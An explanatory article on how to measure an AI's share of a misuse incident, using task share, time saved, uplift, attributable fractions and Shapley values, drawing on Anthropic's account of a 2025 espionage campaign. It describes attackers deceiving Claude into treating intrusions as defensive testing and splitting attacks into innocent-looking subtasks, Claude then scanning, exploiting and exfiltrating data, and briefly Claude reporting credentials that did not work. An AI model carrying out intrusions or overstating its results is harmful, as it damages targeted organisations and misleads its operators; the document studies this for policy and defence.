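# Measuring how much of a real incident an AI system actually did

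## What the question is and why it has several answers

When someone uses an AI system to break into a network, defraud people or work towards a weapon, investigators and the system's developer try to establish how much of the operation the AI carried out and how much difference it made. The question became prominent in November 2025, when Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, described an espionage operation against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people approved the main steps.

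That percentage is a task share, meaning the fraction of an operation's actions or steps that the AI performed. It does not imply that the campaign would have been 80 to 90 percent smaller without Claude. For example, a network scanner, a program that probes machines for weaknesses, already performs thousands of actions that no person would do by hand. If an AI starts the scanner, the AI's share of the actions rises steeply, but the attacker could have started it himself with a few minutes of typing. An attempt can also depend on an AI that performed only one action among hundreds. A novice in a laboratory may ask a model why a step keeps failing, and give up if no answer comes.

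So two further quantities need names. Time saved is how much less human working time an operation needs with AI than without it. Counterfactual uplift is the difference the AI makes to what an actor can achieve. Anthropic made claims about all of these in its account of the campaign, but gave a figure only for the task share. On labour, it wrote that AI agents can now "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers", and on counterfactual uplift, that less experienced and less well-resourced groups can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale.

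### Who sees which part of an incident

A misuse incident is a case in which a person or group, called the threat actor, uses an AI system to cause or attempt harm. Besides hacking, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers fraud, influence operations, surveillance, biological misuse and other areas. Hardly anyone sees everything that happened in such an incident.

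The AI provider has a record of the attacker's prompts, the model's replies and the commands the model issued, with the time of each. The provider can count actions from this record, but it cannot see what the attackers did with another company's model, with their own software or in a meeting. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. It also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, and those teams' work would not appear in Claude's logs unless they used Claude too. The logs can also be wrong about results. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords and other credentials that did not work, so any success reported in a transcript needs to be checked against the victim's systems.

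The victim has the other half of the evidence, which is records of logins, commands and files leaving the network. An incident responder, usually a specialist firm that the victim hires after a breach, uses these records to reconstruct the sequence of events. But a login with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or a program entered it. A rate of several requests per second suggests automation, but an ordinary script can work that fast without any AI. Police can sometimes learn more about the attackers' side, because they can seize computers, demand records from several companies and question suspects. However, they tend to arrive late, and much of what they learn never becomes public.

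An espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Russia shows how the views complement each other. The attackers tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to deliver malicious software to particular guests. Microsoft's threat analysts described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Two months later, Anthropic added that the group had used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its software and to rebuild the software when they did. Accounts of an incident are rarely combined like this, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers and threat analysts build a widely accessible database connecting AI misuse with malicious activity on networks.

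### Attack stages, techniques and agents

Security writers divide a cyberattack into stages and call the sequence the kill chain, a military term that researchers at Lockheed Martin adapted in 2011. In a typical data theft, the attackers gather information about the target (reconnaissance), get into a first machine (initial access), obtain wider permissions there (privilege escalation), spread to other machines (lateral movement), and collect the data and copy it out (exfiltration). An AI may do nearly all of one stage and very little of another, and a single percentage for the whole operation hides this difference.

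ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders behave, provides a finer vocabulary. MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organisation, maintains it. The project began in 2013 with intrusions into Windows networks, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A "tactic" is the intruder's aim at a given moment, such as getting hold of passwords, and a "technique" is a way of achieving that aim. The October 2026 version lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

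MITRE has broken the November 2025 campaign down into about two dozen such entries, from scanning for vulnerabilities to creating a backdoor account. Readers can use these entries to compare the campaign with others step by step, but not to judge how much each step mattered. An entry records that a technique was used, but not how often, how long it took or how much skill it needed, so writing a custom exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) counts the same as listing the files on a machine. MITRE also worked from Anthropic's account, so its breakdown organizes the existing evidence without adding any independent evidence.

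The catalogue entries refer repeatedly to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the attackers ran as an agent. A language model on its own only returns text. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, describes AI agents as systems that can make longer-term plans, operate semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers. A model becomes an agent through its scaffolding, the software that gives it access to tools, records what has happened so far and passes the result of each step to the next. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers' scaffolding split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, distributed them among several instances of Claude and tracked progress.

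Scaffolding complicates any division of credit. The group designed the scaffolding, so an analyst who credits the AI with every action inside it also credits the AI with the group's engineering. Scaffolding also affects the counterfactual. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that offensive agent frameworks anyone can download, such as PentAGI, reproduce much of the same scaffolding. An attacker today therefore starts from a different position than one in early 2025, even with the same model.

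### The comparison case

An analyst with good logs can at least attempt to estimate task share. Time saved and counterfactual uplift are harder to estimate because both require a comparison with the same actor pursuing the same aim without the AI. The result depends a good deal on the baseline, which is the set of tools and help that this imagined actor is assumed to have. A new model may look like a large advance if the actor would otherwise have only a search engine, but it may add little if they already have last year's model.

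Researchers can create the missing comparison with a randomized controlled trial. They randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI, then compare the groups' results. Because chance decides who gets the AI, a difference too large for luck to explain must come from the AI and not from, say, more capable people choosing to use it. Medical researchers have used such trials for decades. AI safety researchers usually call a trial of this kind a "human uplift study".

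Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of this type, and the difficulties they collected bear on every trial result in this field:

- Control groups vary widely. Some get basic internet search, others get human experts or alternative software.
- Real attackers do not volunteer, so students, professionals or domain experts stand in for them, with different motives and under different constraints.
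- Researchers must narrow the task to a few routes in order to study it at all. A finding of no effect on one route leaves the others open.
- Members of a control group can open a chatbot on their own, which patients in a drug trial cannot easily do with the drug.
- Models and users both change. A result from one month may not hold half a year later, and rerunning the trial means recruiting new people.

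Even a well-designed trial gives only an average for a type of person on a type of task, so it cannot establish what the group behind the 2025 campaign would have managed without Claude. An investigator can only estimate that, by combining trial results with what is known about the group's skills and earlier operations.

### What people mean by "uplift"

The word "uplift" appears in nearly all of this literature but has no settled meaning. In its September 2026 account of misuse cases, Anthropic uses it for the capability an attacker gains from AI. It equates this gain with the additional harm done compared with a case without AI, and looks at speed, scale and depth. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute used the word for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks with AI, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The studies aimed to assess "counterfactual impact". *Evaluating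 Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

Others use the word without reference to harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting usages. RAND, a US research organisation, applies the word to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seldom uses it, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

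These definitions can give different answers about the same incident. Suppose an experienced group steals a customer database in two days with an AI's help, and would have needed two weeks without it. By RAND's definition there is uplift, because people performed better. By the AI Safety Institute's, on the most natural reading, there is little, because the group could have carried out the same theft with the tools it already had. OpenAI's definition can't be applied until someone names an earlier model for comparison. Anthropic's gives two answers, because the group worked much faster but this one theft did the same harm. A group that works seven times as fast will probably rob more companies, but that is a further claim about what it does with the extra time.

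Measures vary even within single studies. Aguirre and colleagues, who ran a trial of hacking tasks at RAND for the UK institute, report uplift in completing an attack, in getting started on one ("onboarding" uplift), and in speed. All three are called "uplift" but have different units, so a reader who sees the word in a headline about the trial cannot tell which result it refers to.

Some researchers would like to drop the word "uplift". Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer, because not every uplift study finds that AI improves performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends "treatment effect", the statisticians' term for a difference in either direction, together with a statement of which system, people, outcome and comparison it refers to. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion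 of uplift "not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize". It proposes first describing the danger explicitly, including who might do what and by which steps, and then measuring success at several points along the way. This seems sounder than only changing the term, because a treatment effect would be no more useful than an uplift if the study measured the wrong outcome.

### Who uses the figures

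People who rely on these measurements want different things from them. Network defenders care most about speed. In one 2026 case, Anthropic saw an attacker go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts once a day would have missed the whole attack, and it hardly matters to that team whether the attacker could have done the same thing slowly.

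A court has to assign responsibility to people, and would look first at who decided what. In the 2025 campaign, human operators chose the targets and authorised the use of stolen credentials. If the AI did a large share of the tasks, that does not obviously reduce the operators' guilt, though it could become relevant if a victim sued the developer.

Legislators and regulators need figures that they can compare between companies. Aguirre and colleagues urge them to require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. RAND had already published advice on running uplift studies, in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), partly for developers that the EU's AI Act requires to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models. But a reporting duty would achieve little if each company chose its own measure. Vaccaro and colleagues find that this is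 roughly what happens now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all committed to tracking dangerous assistance, but they use different tasks and criteria to test for it and report the results in different forms.

Those commitments are in the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a developer's safeguards and release decisions to what its models can do. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. An incident can be evidence that a model has reached a threshold, but only if the investigators measured what the threshold describes. Many thresholds refer to increases in human capability or to the automation of expert work, and according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, they often don't specify whether the human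 in the comparison already has help from AI.

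## Three measures and how they come apart

Suppose a data theft consists of 100 actions. Ninety are routine, such as scanning a machine or listing its files, and would take a competent person 20 minutes each. Ten are hard, such as writing an exploit for one particular server, and would take the same person seven hours each. The routine actions add up to 30 hours and the hard ones to 70, for a total of 100 hours of skilled work.

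A skilled team could carry out the whole theft itself, but hands the 90 routine actions to an AI. A novice attempting the same theft can slowly do everything except one hard action, and uses the AI only for that. How much the AI contributed in each case depends heavily on which of the three measures you use.

### Task share

Task share is a simple fraction:

task share = actions performed by the AI / all actions

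For the skilled team it is 90 percent and for the novice 1 percent.

The AI's share depends on what the analyst counts as an action. Suppose each routine action is one command that starts a scanner, which then sends 200 network requests, while each hard action takes 30 commands that send one request each. The skilled team's AI then issued 90 of 390 commands (23 percent) but set off 18,000 of 18,300 requests (98 percent). An analyst who counts ATT&CK techniques might find six in the routine work and nine others in the hard work, and report 40 percent. Counting attack stages is even cruder. If the AI completed one of five stages alone and contributed to the other four, its share is 20 percent or 100 percent, depending on whether partial involvement counts.

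These figures all describe the same operation, and all are calculated correctly. But a percentage is nearly useless for comparing two incidents unless its unit is stated.

Weighting each action by its human-equivalent time, the time a competent person would need for it, removes much of this arbitrariness:

time share = human-equivalent hours of the AI's actions / human-equivalent hours of all actions

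The skilled team's AI now has a share of 30 percent and the novice's 7 percent. Splitting an action into ten smaller commands no longer changes the result, because the hours stay the same. But someone has to estimate the hours, and AI agents do a lot of work that no person would have bothered with. Suppose the team's AI also scans 400 irrelevant machines and finds nothing. At 20 minutes each, that adds 133 hours, and the AI's time share rises from 30 to 70 percent even though the theft is the same. A fairer rule would count only the work that a competent person would have done to reach the same result, including a reasonable number of dead ends. To apply this rule, an analyst has to imagine the operation without AI, so even a weighted task share depends partly on judgment as well as on the logs.

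### Time saved

Let T be the human working time that the operation needs without AI. The AI takes over a fraction f of that time and makes this part s times as fast. The rest, (1 − f)T, stays as it was, and the AI's part shrinks from fT to fT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This formula is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 to show how little a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster. For the skilled team, f is 0.3. If the AI's part takes the people almost no time, f/s is close to zero and the speed-up is about 1/0.7, or 1.43, so the team works about 70 hours instead of 100.

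However much the AI's scanning improves, the speed-up can't exceed 1.43, because the 70 hours of hard work remain. Supervision lowers the speed-up further. If a team member spends five minutes checking each routine action, s is only 4, the total is 77.5 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.29.

An AI that did 90 percent of an attack made the attackers ten times as fast only if the 90 percent refers to human hours and the AI's part took the attackers no time. A reader who puts a 90 percent task share in place of f may wrongly conclude that they worked ten times as fast, because the formula gives a speed-up of 10 when f is 0.9.

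Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected to this in 1988 because people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems. The skilled team might have its AI scan ten times as many machines before choosing where to do the same hard work. This larger job would take 370 hours by hand but still takes 70 with the AI, a speed-up of 5.3. Whether 1.43 or 5.3 is the better figure depends on whether the extra scanning was useful to the team. Neither figure measures the change in elapsed time, which could be larger because an AI can work overnight and on many machines at once, or smaller because people may have to wait for it.

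### Counterfactual uplift

For an attempt that either succeeds or fails, counterfactual uplift is a comparison of two probabilities. Let p1 be the actor's chance of success with the AI and p0 the chance without it:

uplift as a difference = p1 − p0

uplift as a ratio = p1 / p0

Suppose the skilled team has a 60 percent chance of success with or without the AI. The difference is then zero and the ratio is 1. The novice has no chance alone, but a 30 percent chance once the AI has done the one action the novice can't do. The difference is then 30 percentage points and the ratio is infinite.

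| Measure | Skilled team, AI does 90 routine actions | Novice, AI does one hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Task share | 90% | 1% |
| Share of human-equivalent time | 30% | 7% |
| Speed-up | 1.43 | Undefined, since the novice cannot finish alone |
| Chance of success without AI | 60% | 0% |
| Chance of success with AI | 60% | 30% |

The skilled team's zero assumes that time does not matter. Suppose the team depends on a stolen password that stops working after 80 hours of work. The team needs 100 hours without the AI and 70 with it, so the same routine scanning now raises its chance of success from zero to 60 percent. An analyst therefore can't dismiss routine work as harmless without knowing what deadlines the attackers faced.

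Analysts also have to choose between the difference and the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no unit and so allows comparison between tasks. They treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny, since the AI has made something possible that was not possible before. But the ratio is infinite whether the novice's chance rises from zero to 30 percent or to a tenth of a percent. A zero in an experiment also usually means that the success rate was too low for the experiment to detect. If none of 20 people succeeds without AI, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard, and a rate of 30 percent with AI would then be only about twice as high. Ratios are also hard to compare between tasks, because a success rate that starts at 50 percent can at most double, while the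 number of files someone processes in an hour has no such limit. Reporting the probabilities with and without AI avoids most of these problems, because readers can work out whichever comparison they need.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, as well as testing people with and without it. They divide the joint result by the better of the two separate results and call this a synergy ratio. If the AI could carry out the theft by itself 25 percent of the time, the novice's 30 percent with the AI would give a synergy ratio of 1.2. The novice would then add fairly little to what the AI can do alone, which is a different kind of danger from an AI that is useful only when a person is using it.

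### Why causes do not add up to 100 percent

Task shares add up to 100 percent because each action has one performer, but shares of responsibility for the outcome can add up to more. If an AI was responsible for 90 percent of an attack, people may still have been responsible for more than 10 percent. In the novice example, the chance of success would have been zero without the AI, so the AI accounts for all 30 points. The novice also accounts for all 30, because nobody would have attempted the theft without the novice.

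Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the result of several component causes acting together, which would not have produced it if any one had been missing. They give invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. If those who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent. The two shares add up to 142 percent because some cases needed both causes and are counted under each. Adding more causes can raise the sum without limit.

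This has misled scientists. In the 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that workplace exposures caused up to 40 percent of cancers. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancers, so workplace exposures couldn't account for as much as 40 percent. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, since the same cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. Similarly, proof that an attack needed a human expert is not evidence that it could have succeeded without the AI.

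How important a cause appears also depends on what else varies among the cases being compared. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who feeds different kinds of corn to only the susceptible strain, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. Similarly, someone who compares attackers who all have the same AI will find that human skill explains who succeeds, while someone who compares equally skilled attackers with different AIs will credit the AI.

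Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued that dividing an outcome among several causes is meaningless when they act together to produce it. Levine adds that defining a cause more broadly increases the portion assigned to it. For example, counting everyone over 15 as exposed to a risk factor would "explain" practically all breast cancer. An analyst could likewise attribute every network intrusion to software, but the attribution would be useless even though it was correct.

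### From a rise in risk to a single incident

Shares may not add up, but one can still ask how likely it is that a particular successful attack depended on AI. The usual starting point is the relative risk, RR, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The attributable fraction follows from it:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that 2 percent of attempts succeed without AI and 5 percent succeed with it. RR is 2.5 and the attributable fraction is 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. In 1,000 attempts with AI, 50 succeed, compared with 20 expected without it. The extra 30 successes are 60 percent of the 50.

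The probability that any one of those 50 successes was due to AI need not be 60 percent. Greenland and Robins (1988) explain why in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. They distinguish an excess case, which would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure, from an etiologic case, in which the exposure contributed to the disease, even if it only made the disease occur earlier. The attributable fraction, when calculated from risks over a fixed period, covers only excess cases.

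In their main example, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear weapons test, where 18 were expected. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent. If the radiation caused six new leukaemias and had no effect on the other patients, it contributed to 25 percent of the cases. But if it made everyone's leukaemia appear five years sooner, it contributed to all 24. Both accounts fit the data, and a larger study would not distinguish them. In the hacking example, AI may have had no part in the 20 successes that would have occurred anyway, or it may have sped up all of them. AI therefore contributed to between 60 and 100 percent of the successes, and the two success rates can't narrow this range.

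The three measures can differ widely even in a very simple case. Greenland and Robins imagine an exposure that halves the remaining life of everyone exposed, in a population with a constant death rate. The exposure contributes to 100 percent of the deaths. It doubles the death rate, so a calculation from rates gives 50 percent. If we count deaths up to the average survival time without exposure, the excess fraction is 27 percent. An AI that only halved the time to every break-in would produce the same three figures under the same assumptions, and a journalist could correctly call each the share of break-ins "due to AI".

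An attributable fraction, like the average from a trial, holds only for a particular population. The gene for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, leads to severe intellectual disability only in people who eat enough phenylalanine, so its attributable fraction approaches zero in a population where everyone eats a diet low in phenylalanine.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the single-case question an exact form. As Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it, the probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did in fact occur:

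PN = P(no success without AI | AI used and attack succeeded)

This question concerns excess cases, so it excludes attacks that AI only brought forward within the period. Even so, the attributable fraction equals PN only under two assumptions. The first is no confounding, which means that people who used AI and people who did not would have done equally well under the same conditions. The second is monotonicity, which means that AI never turns a success into a failure.

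Incident data will often violate the first assumption. Suppose skilled attackers adopt AI sooner, and the users in the example would have succeeded 4 percent of the time without it, rather than 2 percent. If AI never causes an attack to fail, PN is then (5 − 4)/5, or 20 percent instead of 60 percent. If beginners adopt AI sooner, the true PN is above 60 percent.

Random assignment removes confounding but doesn't ensure monotonicity, which here means that AI never ruins an attempt that would have succeeded without it. Suppose 1,000 attempts with AI produce 50 successes, and 20 of the 1,000 would have succeeded without it. If those 20 are all among the 50, AI was necessary for the other 30, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 60 percent. But AI can also ruin an attempt, for instance by reporting a password that doesn't work or by setting off an alarm. If it ruined all 20, then all 50 successes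 needed AI, and PN is 100 percent. Tian and Pearl prove that without monotonicity the data allow only a range, which is 60 to 100 percent here. Courts have often taken a relative risk above 2 as proof that an exposure more probably than not caused a claimant's disease. Without confounding, that rule is safe because PN must then exceed one half, but some claimants lose under it even though the exposure did cause their disease.

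Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, note that such ranges are often too wide for practical decisions. Their method treats what researchers know about the causes as constraints and computes the highest and lowest probabilities consistent with them. Even simple background knowledge can help a good deal. Suppose half of the 1,000 attempts come from novices, who succeed 4 percent of the time with AI and never without it, and half from experts, who succeed 6 percent of the time with AI and 4 percent without. The overall rates are still 5 and 2 percent, but the probability of necessity is now exactly 100 percent for a successful novice and could be as low as 33 percent for a successful expert. An investigator may therefore learn more about the AI's role by identifying the attacker than by counting every command.

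Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that a case without the cause and without the outcome would have had the outcome if someone had added the cause. With success rates of 2 percent without AI and 5 percent with it, and under both assumptions, this probability is 3/98, or about 3 percent. AI was necessary for most of the successes it was involved in, but giving it to someone who had failed without it would rarely have been enough. A court judging a past attack would want the probability of necessity, while a developer deciding whether to release a model should care more about the probability of sufficiency.

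### Overdetermination and the Shapley value

Counterfactual tests can mislead when an outcome has more causes than it needs, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the skilled team runs both an AI agent and an ordinary scanner, and both find the same unlocked server. Removing either one alone would not prevent the break-in, so by the counterfactual test neither made a difference, even though both found the server.

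In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe a lake shared by a hundred fishermen, where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. No single fisherman could have saved the fish, so each bears almost no blame on an individual counterfactual definition, even though the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first, based on how far it could have changed the outcome and how difficult coordination would have been, and then divide the blame among its members.

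For the division they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what several participants produce together. One imagines the participants joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average. With an AI and one person, and v standing for the chance of success that a given set of participants can reach, the AI's portion is:

½ × [v(AI alone) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(person alone)]

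In the novice's case, v is zero for the novice or the AI alone and 30 percent for both together, so each receives 15 percentage points. If the AI alone could manage 25 percent, it would receive 27.5 points and the novice 2.5. The AI agent and the scanner that found the same server would share the credit equally, which seems more sensible than giving neither any.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, the conditions listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. Roughly, efficiency means that the portions add up to the total and a participant who never adds anything gets nothing, symmetry means that the participants' names make no difference, and linearity means that the portions from two separate games can be added. These are reasonable requirements for a division, but they do not establish that there was anything to divide. In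 a model of risk factors for death, *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors on the lethality* proves that the Shapley value always coincides with an index of "equal attribution". In that paper's example, both methods split each death evenly among the factors present, which is a convention.

The result also depends on who is listed as a participant. Suppose a friend of the novice wrote the scaffolding, and the theft needed the friend, the novice and the AI. Each now gets 10 points, so the AI's share drops from a half to a third even though the AI did nothing differently. The calculation also needs a value for combinations that nobody has observed, such as the AI with the scaffolding but no operator. The number of combinations grows from eight with three participants to 32 with five.

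*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that the Shapley value may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task, which can conflict with how people think about responsibility. Most people would hold an operator fully to blame for ordering a theft with one sentence and leaving an AI to carry it out. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the number such a measure produces may have no meaning of its own, though it can still rank causes by their relevance. The Shapley value could therefore help an analyst decide which of several tools to examine first, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the percentage of an attack that an AI caused.

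### Bottlenecks

The novice's result comes from the structure of the operation. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently of the others, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

p = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Suppose a novice has to complete 100 actions, and the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step. The novice always manages the 90 routine actions and has an 87.5 percent chance at each of nine hard ones, but no chance at the tenth hard one, so the overall chance is zero. Perfect help with the other 99 actions would leave it at zero, but perfect help with the tenth hard action alone would raise it to 0.875^9, or about 30 percent. The overall chance can never be higher than the chance at the weakest step.

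The benefit of an AI therefore depends on which other obstacles remain. If two actions were beyond the novice, an AI that solved only one of them would add nothing, and the next model, if it solved both, would seem like a sudden leap. Once the tenth action is no longer an obstacle, making any one of the other nine certain to succeed raises the chance only from 30 to 34 percent. So adding up the help measured at single steps doesn't give the uplift for the whole operation.

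People also tend to give the credit to the last condition to be met. In Rothman and Greenland's example, flipping a switch seems to cause the light because the wiring, power supply and bulb are already in place, and nobody thinks about them until one fails. Similarly, when an attack becomes possible soon after a new model is released, the model may be only the last condition to be met, with leaked passwords, public exploit code and years of practice already in place.

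Routine work can sometimes get around a bottleneck through repetition. If each attempt at a hard step has a 5 percent chance of success and a person has the patience for only one, an AI that makes 50 independent attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. This works only if the attempts are independent and failure has no serious consequences. Fifty attempts on a server that has no flaw will all fail, and they may well alert the defenders.

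### Substitution

The figures for counterfactual uplift so far have not specified a baseline. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) describes the same choice of baseline in medicine, where researchers can test a drug against a placebo or an existing treatment. Suppose the novice has a 30 percent chance with a new model, 25 percent with last year's model, 30 percent with a competitor's current model and none with a search engine alone. The new model's uplift is then 5 points over last year's model, zero over the competitor's model and 30 points over the search engine.

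Levine would put the question in terms of an intervention. She argues that an estimate of how many deaths eliminating obesity would prevent means little until someone specifies how to eliminate it, because exercise and liposuction would have different effects on health. There are also several ways to remove an AI from an attack. If its developer closes the attacker's account, the attacker may switch to another service the same afternoon. If the developer never releases the model, other attackers can't use it either, but competitors' models remain available. If no company offers a model of that strength, the novice may have to hire an expert, which costs money and involves someone who could talk to the police.

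Substitution can also hide the combined effect of several models. Suppose two companies sell interchangeable models, and a novice has a 30 percent chance of success with either or both but no chance with neither. Withdrawing one model changes nothing, so each company can correctly report that its own model gives the novice no uplift over what is already available. The Shapley value would assign 20 of the 30 percentage points to the novice and 5 to each model. A regulator would probably learn more by comparing the novice's chance with both models to the chance with neither.

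## How the figure of 80 to 90 percent was reached

Anthropic estimates that Claude performed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. This figure is a share of tasks, so it depends on what counts as an action, which the full report does not define. The report names the kinds of evidence behind the estimate, describes each stage of the attacks and gives timings for two sequences of work. These details are enough to test which ways of counting could have produced the figure.

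### The evidence and the denominators

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. It based the estimate of 80 to 90 percent on operational tempo, request volumes and activity patterns. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several per second. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, so Anthropic concluded that the model was analysing stolen material itself rather than explaining things to a human reader.

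Anthropic's shorter announcement of 13 November overstated the request rate as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second, but did not change the figure of 80 to 90 percent. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take less than 17 minutes.

Even at the corrected rate, a person could not have typed each command. The rate is weaker evidence about how closely people supervised, because the attackers ran many instances of Claude at once. Ten instances that each send one request every three seconds together send more than three a second. The imbalance between input and output is evidence about who read the stolen files. Neither observation can distinguish an AI share of 85 percent from one of 65 or 98 percent, so an analyst has to count something to estimate the share that precisely.

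The report also measures Claude's work and the operators' work against different totals. It puts Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and the operators' engagement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The ranges add up to 100 percent, as shares of a single total would, but total effort ought to include non-tactical work, such as choosing targets and building the attack software. If the operators did all of that work, it made up a quarter of the total effort, and Claude did 85 percent of the rest, Claude's share of the total would be about 64 percent.

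Later statements added more denominators. The November announcement refers to 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In his written testimony he applied the percentage to the campaign's tasks, but when he spoke to the committee he applied it to work that had previously required humans. The spoken definition should give a lower share than a count of everything Claude did, because it leaves out any extra checks that a human team wouldn't have bothered with. The range stayed the same each time the wording changed, so it is probably a rough judgment that nobody recalculated.

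Graham's written statement also contains a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He offered the 80 to 90 percent as an example of this, and the two figures are almost the same, since ten of eleven people is 91 percent. He did not explain how Anthropic arrived at ten people, so the estimate can't confirm the percentage, even though it looks like a separate measurement of labour, closer to human-equivalent time than to a count of tasks.

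### Where people made the decisions

The full report divides the attacks into six phases, with people most active at the start and at a few points of approval.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave the initial direction |
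| Finding flaws | Looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
| Data collection | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take in the end |
| Documentation | Kept detailed records throughout | Could use the records to hand work over or resume it |

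According to the announcement, people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report lists about five: entering a target, approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorising the use of stolen credentials, allowing access to particularly sensitive systems, and deciding what data to take and keep. "Campaign" here presumably means the attack on one organisation, since six decisions could hardly have covered these approvals for about 30 organisations. On that reading, the operators made at most about 180 critical decisions, and probably far fewer, because most of the attacks failed and many can't have reached the later approvals.

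These decisions were few, but the attack depended heavily on them. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack "fundamentally required" a human operator at various points to progress. His statement does not show how much judgment the operators supplied. An operator who rejects half of Claude's proposals steers the attack far more than one who approves them all. Anthropic did not report how often the operators refused or redirected what Claude proposed, which would have been more informative than the count of decision points.

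### What the timings imply

For finding and exploiting a flaw, Anthropic gives one to four hours of work by Claude and 2 to 10 minutes by the operator. For extracting a database, it gives two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of clock time follows directly:

human share = human minutes / (human minutes + AI minutes)

In the exploitation sequence, the human share of working time is lowest, at 0.8 percent, if 2 minutes of human work went with four hours of AI work. It is highest, at 14 percent, if 10 minutes went with one hour. For the database sequence, the range is 1.4 to 14 percent. If longer AI jobs had longer human reviews, the human share was 3 to 5 percent in both sequences.

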